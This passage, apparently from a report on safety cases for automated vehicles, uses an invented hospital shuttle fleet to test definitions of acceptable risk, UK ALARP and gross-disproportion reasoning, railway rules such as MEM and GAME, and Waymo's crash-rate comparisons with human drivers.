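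Independent review narrows this gap only a little. Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme against industry best practices and standards. But a few months earlier, Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) had acknowledged that the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness. An auditor can confirm that Waymo follows a rigorous process, but there is no agreed threshold to compare with Waymo's own.

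The published position has changed little since. In its testimony for a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 (date from Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China*, 2026), Waymo described 12 methodologies and "internal acceptance criteria". In September 2026, Waymo was still referring readers to a paper for the criteria.

### When a low average is not enough

Developers often rely on an average, such as an injury rate lower than that of human drivers. Koopman and Widen argue that a system can do well on average and still be unacceptable, for three reasons that affect how a top claim should be worded.

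A system that reduces total injuries can still pose an unreasonable risk if it drives negligently. One driving automation system was recalled because its maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Even if a study found that rolling stops reduced injuries overall by preventing rear-end collisions, the system would still be designed to break the law. A human driver could not defend a rolling stop by citing the national accident rate, and if the system hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, a court could likewise treat that as negligent driving.

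Risk can also shift onto vulnerable people. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. On the hospital campus, suppose the old minibuses caused one serious injury per million kilometres, and wheelchair users, who make up 5 per cent of passengers, suffered 5 per cent of the injuries. The shuttles cause 0.8 per million kilometres, but wheelchair users suffer half of them because the ramps are badly designed. The overall injury rate has fallen by a fifth, while the rate for wheelchair users has risen eightfold.

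The third reason is recurring faults. Koopman and Widen mention an investigation into a driving automation system that had been involved in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, with 15 injuries and one death. More recently, Waymo recalled its software in late 2025 after its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses with their stop signs out. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

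Waymo's September post claims a 93 per cent reduction in injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians. Even if that figure is right, it does not settle the question about school buses. A fault that the company knew about and thought it had fixed differs from the general risk that remains after careful work, because the company can act on the fault.

Favarò and colleagues accept part of this argument. They see no need to choose between average outcomes and behaviour in single events, and their criteria include traffic rules and vulnerable road users. But none of their twelve criteria sets a separate limit on the risk to people in disadvantaged areas. Koopman and Widen consider this important because 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents that the San Francisco Fire Department had reported occurred around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district.

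An obvious objection is that constraints of this kind could lead to more deaths, for example if regulators reject a system that halves deaths but treats pedestrians worse. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that constraints may reduce the net benefit, but think people will rightly refuse some ways of obtaining it. This disagreement is moral, so more crash data would not settle it.

Their proposed definition also has a gap. Under it, a system is acceptable if a safety case shows that the system meets all the safety constraints stakeholders have set for it. Their list of possible constraints includes absence of unreasonable risk, so the undefined term could re-enter the definition. Their argument is most useful when an author writes each constraint so that observers can see when a vehicle breaks it, as in "stops for every school bus with its stop sign out".

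### A rule with a number in it

The railway standard EN 50126 describes minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a rule that sets a numerical limit on risk. The rule starts from the lowest death rate of any age group in developed countries, which the standard puts at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year, for children between 5 and 15. A new technical system must not raise that rate significantly, which in practice means adding at most 1 death per 100,000 people a year, a twentieth of the starting figure. The corresponding limits are 1 serious injury per 10,000 people a year and 1 light injury per 1,000. The limit on deaths is stricter for systems that could kill many people in one accident.

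To apply the rule, the hospital needs to know how many people the shuttles put at risk. Suppose it is 5,000. MEM then allows 0.05 deaths a year, or one every 20 years, and 0.5 serious injuries a year. The fleet drives 438,000 km a year, so the team's limit of one serious injury per million kilometres allows about 0.44 a year. If the two definitions of serious injury roughly match, the team's limit is slightly stricter than MEM, which gives the hospital a reason for choosing it.

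The result depends heavily on the number of people. With 20,000 people on campus, the same ten shuttles could cause four times as many serious injuries and still comply. But MEM is meant to protect individuals, so the team should also apply it to those at greatest risk. In the example with the badly designed ramps, the fleet would cause 0.35 serious injuries a year, which is below the limit of 0.5. Wheelchair users would suffer half of those injuries, and if there are 250 of them, each would face a risk of about 7 in 10,000 a year. That is seven times what MEM allows, and the team would miss it by checking only the average risk.

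MEM also has weaknesses. The hospital could not confirm from its own record that it meets the limit on deaths, because the service would have to run for about 60 years without a death to show this with 95 per cent confidence. The rule also ignores benefits. Road traffic in the United States kills about 40,000 of some 340 million people a year, or roughly 12 per 100,000. If automated vehicles replaced all of that traffic and halved the deaths, the death rate would still be six times the MEM limit. If each operator's fleet counted as a separate system, every operator could claim the full allowance.

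### Should the term stay open?

One reason to leave the term open is that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 apply to many vehicles in many countries, and a limit suitable for a hospital shuttle might be wrong for a lorry in a mine. A committee of engineers also has no obvious authority to decide how much risk a society should accept. Some relevant matters are also hard to quantify. Favarò and colleagues rely on judgement to combine twelve kinds of evidence because they know of no sound way to add them up. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) makes the related point that "safe enough" is an argument and not just a number.

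The argument for a numerical limit is that people can find out when a developer has missed it. A stated limit also lets a regulator compare two developers, and it lets the people who bear the risk see how much of it a company will accept. Favarò and colleagues expect that industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks, so their disagreement with advocates of numerical limits is partly about when to set them.

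The arguments for leaving "unreasonable risk" open are much stronger for a standard than for a safety case. A standard has to cover systems that do not exist yet, but the hospital knows its route, vehicles and passengers, so the variety of uses no longer justifies leaving the term open. Different risks are still hard to add up, which is a reason to state several limits rather than none. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes something similar for automated vehicles, with global acceptance criteria for the vehicle and separate criteria for particular scenarios.

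The hospital could therefore define "absence of unreasonable risk" by three conditions set before the service opens: the fleet causes fewer than one serious injury per million kilometres, no group of passengers faces a risk of serious injury above 1 in 10,000 a year, and the hospital suspends the service if a dangerous fault recurs after a fix. People may still object that the limits are too loose, but they will know exactly what the limits are. The conditions don't settle whether the hospital could cheaply make the shuttles safer than the limits require, a question it would have to answer before claiming that risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

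## Judging a claim that risk is as low as reasonably practicable

A British hospital whose shuttles met the three conditions would still break the law if it left a risk that it could remove for a few hundred pounds. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to ensure the safety of their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP) and gives other people, such as patients, similar protection. Safety engineers usually express this duty as a claim that risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This claim depends on what more the operator could do to reduce the risk, so a reviewer cannot check it from injury rates alone.

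### The test and its arithmetic

The usual reading of the phrase comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to keep the roof and sides of underground travelling roads secure. An owner who breached this duty was liable unless he could prove that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable (CASCAIDr, 2017). Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Before any accident, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

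The test therefore favours safety. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells its inspectors to presume that an operator will adopt a measure unless the operator shows that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five staff from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, and spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

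For cases in between, operators may need a cost-benefit analysis, and HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* explains what to count. An operator may include the cost of installing, running and maintaining the measure, but must subtract any savings and leave out costs that fall on other people. The benefit is the monetary value of the deaths, injuries and illnesses that the measure would prevent. If the cost is more than the benefit multiplied by a disproportion factor, the operator may refuse the measure. In HSE's example, a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over 25 years is worth about £9,300, so at a factor of 10 the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

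The courts have never fixed the factor, and HSE has no formula for it, only the principle that it should rise with the risk. HSE's inspectors do have rules of thumb, which go back to its submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent group that the Prime Minister commissioned, reports in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that nuclear operators instead use 10 for a plant at the regulator's upper benchmark of risk and 1 at the lower benchmark. HSE insists that the disproportion must always be gross, but at a factor of 1 an operator can refuse a measure that costs barely more than it is worth, which few people would call gross disproportion.

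### How large the risk is to begin with

Since the factor depends on the size of the risk, the reviewer needs a way to tell a high risk from a low one. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three regions. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million a year, for either group, the risk is "broadly acceptable". Risks in between are "tolerable" if the operator keeps them as low as reasonably practicable. HSE also proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be no higher than 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk to be just tolerable.

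HSE stresses that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable". It means that society is willing to live with a risk to gain some benefit, and is confident that somebody is controlling the risk properly. The automated driving vocabulary in *Risk Management Core* treats the two words as synonyms, so a safety case that took its definitions from there and its limits from HSE would use "tolerable" in two senses.

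Meeting the upper limits proves very little. HSE says they "rarely bite" because risks in most British industries are much lower, and it calls them guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks. The main constraint is the duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable. That duty continues even in the broadly acceptable region, although HSE would not usually press for further risk reduction there.

Suppose the shuttles are expected to kill 0.002 people a year, or one every 500 years, among the 5,000 people on the campus. The average risk is 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is broadly acceptable. But HSE assesses risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard. If the 250 wheelchair users bear half of the risk, as with the badly designed ramps, each faces about 1 in 250,000 a year, which is in the tolerable region. A reviewer who sees only the average might accept too low a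 factor.

### Do ALARP and SFAIRP differ?

HSE holds that ALARP and SFAIRP "mean essentially the same thing" and call for the same tests, though legal documents must use whichever phrase is in the legislation. ONR, the nuclear regulator, likewise describes ALARP as a convenient way to express the SFAIRP duty.

The argument that the two phrases differ in practice starts from their grammar. "So far as is reasonably practicable" qualifies what an employer must do, whereas "as low as reasonably practicable" describes a level of risk. Someone who thinks of ALARP as a level may choose a number, show that the risk is below it and stop, but someone who thinks about the duty has to list the precautions still available and give a reason for refusing each one.

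This difference matters in the current debate about nuclear regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended that ministers direct the regulators to deem any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level ALARP, unless there are strong and compelling reasons not to. It had considered a fixed "safe harbour", below which a risk would automatically count as ALARP, but preferred a presumption that regulators could override. Either rule would let an operator argue mainly from a numerical risk estimate. HSE's present guidance still requires a cheap and effective precaution, however low the risk already is.

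HSE's interpretation is the better guide to current British law, but a reviewer should still check which interpretation the author had in mind. If the only evidence is an injury rate below the hospital's limit, the author meant a level of risk.

### A £150,000 sensor upgrade

All the inputs in this example are invented. A supplier offers the hospital better sensors for £150,000, which would halve expected deaths from 0.002 to 0.001 a year. Over ten years, the upgrade would prevent 0.01 deaths. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £20,000 and the cost is 7.5 times that. At a disproportion factor of 10 the hospital must buy the sensors, but at a factor of 3 it may refuse.

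The £2 million is a round figure for the example, not an official one. HSE's checklist uses £1,336,800, but that is at 2003 prices. HSE says the value should rise in real terms each year with national income per head, so the hospital should take a current value from the government's appraisal guidance and state its year. The table shows how much this choice and a few others can matter.

| Change to the calculation | Benefit | Cost ÷ benefit | Required at 3? | Required at 10? |
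|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £20,000 | 7.5 | No | Yes |
| Use HSE's 2003 value for a death | £13,400 | 11.2 | No | No |
| Discount future benefits at 1.5 per cent a year | £18,400 | 8.1 | No | Yes |
| Assume the sensors prevent three times as many deaths | £60,000 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Also count two serious injuries prevented over ten years | £81,300 | 1.8 | Yes | Yes |

The last row values a serious injury at about 1.5 per cent of a death, the same ratio as in HSE's checklist. A team that thinks of the sensors as a way to prevent deaths could easily leave out injuries, but doing so reverses the answer at a factor of 3.

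The row with three times as many deaths matters because, according to HSE, the inputs to such calculations are often uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the calculation already uses the extreme value, HSE is not convinced by a ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that uncertainty. Here the ratio of 7.5 is only 2.5 times the disproportion factor of 3, so an HSE inspector could reject the hospital's refusal even after agreeing that 3 was the right disproportion factor.

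The starting point can also change the result. Suppose a £40,000 alarm would cut expected deaths to 0.0014 a year. Its benefit is £12,000, so its ratio of cost to benefit is 3.3. HSE compares each option with the present situation and expects the operator to choose whichever leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost. At a disproportion factor of 10, the hospital must buy the sensors. But if it installs the alarm first and then considers the sensors, they would prevent only 0.0004 deaths a year. Their benefit falls to £8,000 and their ratio rises to almost 19, so the hospital can refuse them. Each calculation looks sound by itself, so the reviewer needs to know the order in which the hospital made its decisions.

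### What a reviewer needs to see

To evaluate an ALARP claim, a reviewer needs the options considered, the costs, the disproportion factor, the good practice relied on and the date. Authors who omit one of these rarely leave a visible gap. They are more likely to write a sentence that sounds like a conclusion, as in these invented examples.

| Missing item | What the document might contain | What the reviewer cannot tell |
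|---|---|---|
| Options | "We have taken all practicable measures." | Whether anyone considered the sensors |
| Costs | "Better sensors would be prohibitively expensive." | Whether the price is £15,000 or £1.5 million, and whether the authors mean that the hospital is short of money |
| Factor | "The cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit." | Whether the authors would also refuse at a factor of 10 |
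| Good practice | "The shuttles follow industry best practice." | Which document, which edition, and which hazards it covers |
| Date | "Risks are ALARP." | Whether the price of the sensors has fallen since |

A list of options should include partial ones. HSE expects operators to check whether a measure that is too expensive for a whole system would be practicable in certain places. If two of the ten shuttles serve the busiest stops and account for 60 per cent of the risk, fitting sensors to those two would cost £30,000 and bring a benefit of £12,000. The cost is 2.5 times the benefit, so the hospital would have to fit them even at a factor of 3. The list should also record any new hazard that an option creates. If the sensors make the shuttles brake hard more often, more passengers may fall, and the hospital would have to control that risk too.

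When an operator argues that a precaution costs too much, the reviewer should check whether the argument rests on the operator's own finances. HSE ignores the operator's ability to pay, so lack of money does not excuse a small hospital from a precaution that a rich one would have to take.

Good practice usually matters more than cost-benefit analysis. HSE decides most cases by comparing what an operator does with established practice that it accepts as satisfying the law, such as official codes and guidance. An operator cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. If HSE recognised the better sensors as good practice for shuttles, the hospital would have to fit them or something at least as effective, regardless of the ratio of 7.5. A practice does not qualify merely because everyone in an industry follows it,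 or because a few ambitious companies do.

When a new technology has no recognised good practice, HSE expects operators to follow whatever existing practice fits and work out the rest from first principles. "Industry best practice" is therefore a weak phrase in a safety case for automated shuttles. It may refer to good practice for minibuses, which covers ramps and seat belts but not sensors.

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found the opposite problem in the nuclear industry, where operators treat regulators' guidance on good practice as rules. Each new plant's features then become the expectation for the next, and standards rise without a clear increase in risk. When one company proposed an established reactor design with its fuel pool on an upper deck, some inspectors cited the limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. One suggested alternative needed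 a ramp 230 metres long. The regulator eventually accepted the original layout. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that ONR has since published a policy emphasising that good practice is a regulatory concept and not part of the law. A reviewer therefore needs to know why a cited practice is relevant.

The date matters because prices, knowledge and standards change. If the price of the sensors fell to £55,000, the ratio would be 2.75 and the hospital could no longer justify refusing them at a factor of 3. HSE also accepts that an old plant may remain riskier than a new one, since fitting a device later usually costs more than including it in the design. A hospital that considers the sensors after buying its shuttles may therefore face a higher ratio than one that ordered them together.

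### Can anyone but a court decide?

HSE acknowledges that the courts ultimately decide whether an operator has complied. One might conclude that nobody can evaluate an ALARP claim until after a prosecution, probably once someone has been hurt, and that a reviewer's opinion before then is only a guess about what a judge would think.

That conclusion is partly wrong about timing. HSE can reject a safety case or stop further work before a plant opens. ONR notes that the duty covers any reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm, even if no harm has occurred. Asquith required the owner to weigh the risk before the accident, so a court hearing the case later has to ask what the operator could have worked out beforehand.

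A reviewer can also audit the reasoning without predicting a verdict, by checking the arithmetic, asking for options the authors left out, and recalculating the ratio with other inputs. But the reviewer cannot determine the right factor this way. Two careful reviewers who use factors of 3 and 10 will disagree about the sensors, and only a court or new legislation could settle who is right in law.

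The hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by stating the factor in the claim: "On 1 March 2027, every further safety measure available from the hospital's suppliers would cost more than ten times the value of the harm it would prevent." The sensor offer would refute that claim without a court ruling. An injury would not refute it, because a risk that is as low as reasonably practicable can still cause accidents, as HSE reminds its own staff. A judge might later decide that ten was the wrong factor, but the claim would have had a definite meaning from the start.

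### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission objected to the British wording itself. A 1989 European directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", without mentioning practicability. The Commission complained in 1997 and took the United Kingdom to court in 2005. It argued that the British clause let employers escape responsibility by showing that precautions would have been grossly disproportionate, according to the European Court of Justice's judgment, *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007). The Commission also pointed out that the directive's preamble puts workers' safety above purely economic considerations.

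The British government replied that the directive required a safe workplace, not a risk-free one, and that the defence was narrow. The employer had to show gross disproportion, and its own financial position did not count.

The court dismissed the case. It found that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault. The Commission had conceded that employers need not eliminate all risk, and that some risks might be too small to need any precaution. The Commission still called the duty absolute, but had not explained clearly enough what it involved apart from liability after an accident. The court therefore could not tell how the British clause narrowed the duty.

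The court held only that the Commission had failed to prove its case, which did not amount to endorsing "reasonably practicable". Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, a commentary for Scottish lawyers, complained of the judgment's "Delphic obscurity". But the Commission's difficulty shows why removing the qualification may not make a top claim clearer. Once the Commission admitted that some risk could remain, it needed a rule for how much, and "ensure safety" does not contain one.

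### Is gross disproportion the right test?

The test also has critics in Britain. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in a magazine for safety professionals, notes that Edwards was a personal-injury claim rather than a criminal case and predates the 1974 Act. In the 2011 case of Baker v Quantum, which also depended on what "safe" means in factory law, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce reports that some people consider his remark binding and others do not, and concludes that the case law is inconsistent.

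The factor itself is open to an economic objection. Spending £150,000 on the sensors prevents 0.01 deaths, while spending it on a measure whose cost equalled its benefit would prevent 0.075. A high factor can therefore lead to more deaths if the money would otherwise have gone to safety. But the hospital might instead spend it on a car park, and the patients who ride in the shuttles may gain nothing from precautions elsewhere. HSE also defends the bias because it partly compensates for imprecise estimates, whose consequences are worse when the risk is high. These replies justify some factor above 1, but they do not show that it should be 10.

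The taskforce wants secondary legislation to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. The test would take account of the hazard, its likelihood, the scale of the harm, the cost and difficulty of a safety measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expects the change to matter well beyond the nuclear industry. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, isn't neutral, because it had proposed substantively the same test to the taskforce.

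The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. The taskforce wanted the new test by June 2026, but Wangmo reports that the Centre for British Progress, which has been tracking the reforms, found significant progress on only ten recommendations by the end of September. Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

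In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to drop a similar phrase, "as low as reasonably achievable", from its radiation rules, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). It had concluded that its current standards allow too much subjectivity. But it rejected a single dose below which radiation would count as safe, because the scientific evidence does not support one.

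The British proposal would probably let the hospital refuse the sensors, since few people would call a cost of 7.5 times the benefit proportionate. It would not make the claim more exact, because it gives the six considerations no weights and sets no factor for the test. Two operators could still reach opposite conclusions about the same upgrade, as they can now by using factors of 3 and 10.

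## Claiming to be as safe as, or safer than, a baseline

A hospital that claims the risk from its shuttles is as low as reasonably practicable has to defend every precaution it rejected. If it instead claims that the shuttles are at least as safe as the minibuses they replace, nobody has to put a value on a life or decide how much risk society should bear, because patients already accept the minibuses. But the hospital still has to choose what to compare and how, and the same safety record can pass or fail depending on those choices.

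### From French railways to German roads

French railway engineers made the comparison into a rule called GAME, "globalement au moins équivalent" (overall at least equivalent). An older version is GAMAB, "globalement au moins aussi bon" (overall at least as good). Both require a new rail system to be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in service. EN 50126, the railway standard that contains the MEM limit on added deaths, describes this requirement as another way to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

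The word "overall" lets an improvement in one place offset a deterioration elsewhere. Suppose the old minibuses caused 2.0 injury events per million kilometres, counting any event that hurts someone, however slightly. Collisions accounted for 1.5 and falls on board for 0.5. The shuttles cause 1.5 events per million kilometres, made up of 0.6 collisions and 0.9 falls. They pass the GAME test, although passengers now fall almost twice as often. They would pass even if the hospital could have prevented the extra falls cheaply, which British law would still require it to do.

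GAME also assumes that the existing system is safe enough. European rail law is stricter on this point. Regulation 402/2013 sets out a common method for assessing significant changes to a railway, and allows engineers to accept the risk from a hazard by applying a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar "reference system", or estimating the risk explicitly. A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment must also resemble those of the new system.

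The hospital's minibuses might not meet those conditions. If they were built before modern wheelchair restraints and no authority would approve them now, the team could not use them as a reference, however many kilometres they had covered. The minibuses also had a driver who could help a passenger who fell, so their functions differ from those of a driverless shuttle.

In 2017, an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry applied a similar idea to automated cars. It concluded that licensing them is not justifiable unless they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. This is slightly stricter than GAME, because a car that caused exactly as much harm as human drivers would fail. The commission also treated the positive balance as necessary but not sufficient. For example, it said that those who create the risks of mobility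 must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

Engineers later adopted the phrase "positive risk balance", but with a different emphasis. The technical report ISO/TR 4804 (2020) includes in it the expectation that automated vehicles will cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers do. A fleet that halved the number of crashes but made each one three times as harmful would meet that expectation, but it would fail the commission's test because it would cause more harm overall.

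### The careful and competent driver

A baseline taken from existing traffic includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher baseline. It requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that road safety in Great Britain will be better than it would have been without those vehicles.

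The statement is still a draft. The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, proposes ten principles. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the government to lay the final version before Parliament in 2027.

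The Law Commissions, which reviewed the law before the Act, considered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful", 56 per cent of respondents agreed and 39 per cent did not. Some wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that vehicles could meet this one.

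The Act's two aims can conflict. A shuttle that is safer than the minibus it replaces but less safe than a careful driver meets only the second aim. Shuttles can also meet only the first. Suppose they cause 1.1 injury events per million km, which is better than a careful driver's 1.2, but are so convenient that they cover 438,000 km a year where the minibuses covered 200,000. Injury events on campus then rise from 0.40 to 0.48 a year.

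The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely. This benchmark is also not numerical, since a court uses it to assess a particular piece of driving and does not need to know how often careful drivers crash. Members of the public in the department's workshops also described careful driving as behaviour, not as statistics, and often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous.

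The draft follows the same approach. Its principles concern behaviour such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The UK government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers, and road safety will improve. That inference needs its own evidence. A shuttle could match a careful driver in every behaviour an examiner checks and still injure more people, for instance because it brakes harder than a person would or has no driver to notice an unsteady passenger.

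Some respondents suggested a numerical standard instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government rejected this because early fleets will be too small for statistically significant results, police data are unreliable in some areas, and nobody can know a vehicle's collision record before authorising it. These are good reasons not to make a collision rate a condition of authorisation, but weaker reasons not to estimate the rate of careful drivers at all. The Act requires ministers to report every year on how the fleet performs, including whether it meets the two aims, and they need some such estimate to compare the fleet's collisions with those of careful drivers.

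The last of the ten principles nearly defines the baseline. When a developer compares its vehicles with people, the data should represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", in comparable places and circumstances. Under the sixth principle, developers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is looser than the government's explanation that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group. A moderate increase in risk to cyclists would conflict with that explanation but might still comply with the principle.

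### Choices that decide the answer

The shuttles have 1.5 injury events per million kilometres, which is 25 per cent fewer than the minibuses' 2.0 but 25 per cent more than the 1.2 that the hospital estimates for careful drivers. "Safer than human drivers" is therefore true or false depending on which drivers the author means. The table shows how other choices change the result, assuming that the hospital knows all of these invented rates exactly. It does not cover how much driving the hospital would need to establish them.

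| Choice | What the hospital compares | Baseline | Shuttles | Do the shuttles pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All injury events, minibuses as people drove them | 2.0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Baseline | All injury events, careful drivers only | 1.2 | 1.5 | No |
| Harms | Injuries in collisions, against the minibuses | 1.5 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Harms | Falls on board, against the minibuses | 0.5 | 0.9 | No |
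| Unit | Events per million passenger-kilometres | 0.25 | 0.375 | No |
| Conditions | Events per million kilometres in good weather | 1.0 | 1.5 | No |

The row on passenger-kilometres assumes that the minibuses carried eight people on average and the shuttles carry four. Each shuttle journey is safer for the vehicle and everyone around it, but the shuttles have to drive twice as far to move the same number of patients.

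The last row assumes that the hospital suspends the shuttles in heavy rain, snow and ice. The minibuses drove a fifth of their kilometres in that weather. They had 6.0 injury events per million kilometres in those conditions and 1.0 the rest of the time, which gives the average of 2.0. The shuttles beat that average only because they do not run in bad weather. In conditions where both run, the shuttles' rate of injury events is 50 per cent higher than the minibuses'.

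The careful-driver figure also depends on how the team calculates it. Suppose the hospital's records show that the driver was speeding, tired or distracted in 40 per cent of the minibuses' injury events. Leaving those events out reduces the rate from 2.0 to 1.2 events per million kilometres. But the team should also leave out the kilometres that people drove while speeding, tired or distracted. If those were 10 per cent of the total, the careful-driver rate is 1.33 and the shuttles still fail. If they were 25 per cent, the rate is 1.6 and the shuttles pass. Accident records do not contain this percentage because they leave out trips without accidents.

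The hospital must also choose between comparing one average and comparing each group, such as wheelchair users, separately. Smaller groups have fewer accidents, so it takes longer to get results for them.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo's robotaxis have the best-documented comparison of this kind. The newest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The study is Waymo's own, and its benchmarks come from police crash records and estimates of the distance people drive. Waymo's vehicles had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than the human benchmarks. They also had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 82 per cent fewer that injured motorcyclists.

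Waymo's *Safety Impact* web page, which the company updates, now covers much more driving, with 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. It claims 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 82 per cent fewer with any injury. All these figures count crashes regardless of fault.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash accounts that companies must send to the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. This filter was needed because companies had to report even trivial contact, whereas people leave many real crashes unreported. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for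 human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

By both methods, Waymo's vehicles crash less than human drivers, but the estimates differ on how much less and on how dangerous the human drivers are. The table compares the two methods' figures for crashes that injured someone. The figures cover different periods, and Waymo's run to June 2026.

| City | Human rate per million miles, Teoh and colleagues | Human rate per million miles, Waymo | Waymo's reduction, Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's reduction, Waymo |
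|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 81% | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 77% | 65% |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 76% | 90% |

Most of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles seems to come from Waymo raising its human benchmark to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes it assumes people don't report. Dividing the IIHS rates by 0.68 gives 1.96 and 2.54, almost exactly Waymo's benchmarks. In San Francisco, the same adjustment gives only 1.87, and Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times that.

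Geography is the most likely explanation. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its vehicles drive most. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, because a robotaxi in a crowded city centre should not be compared with a car in a quiet suburb. But it makes the benchmark depend on a model of how risk varies between streets, which greatly affects the result here. Against Teoh and colleagues' benchmark of 1.87, Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be 64 per cent lower, not 90 per cent.

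The result also depends on which crashes are counted. For all police-reportable crashes, including those without injuries, the IIHS study found a reduction of 35 per cent in San Francisco. For cyclists, it found a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, but this is based on only three crashes, and the interval of 0.38 to 3.69 is compatible with a large improvement or a large deterioration. Waymo reports 86 per cent fewer crashes that injure cyclists over its longer record.

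Injury counts favour vehicles that travel empty. In 31 of the 64 driverless crashes that the IIHS researchers counted, the Waymo vehicle was empty. Jang (2026) estimated the size of this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering every company that reports to the federal government. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the automated vehicles' more serious crashes, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. Among the automated vehicles with passengers, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. An empty car benefits the public by putting fewer people at risk, although this benefit shrinks if robotaxis add traffic, and it is not evidence that passengers are safer.

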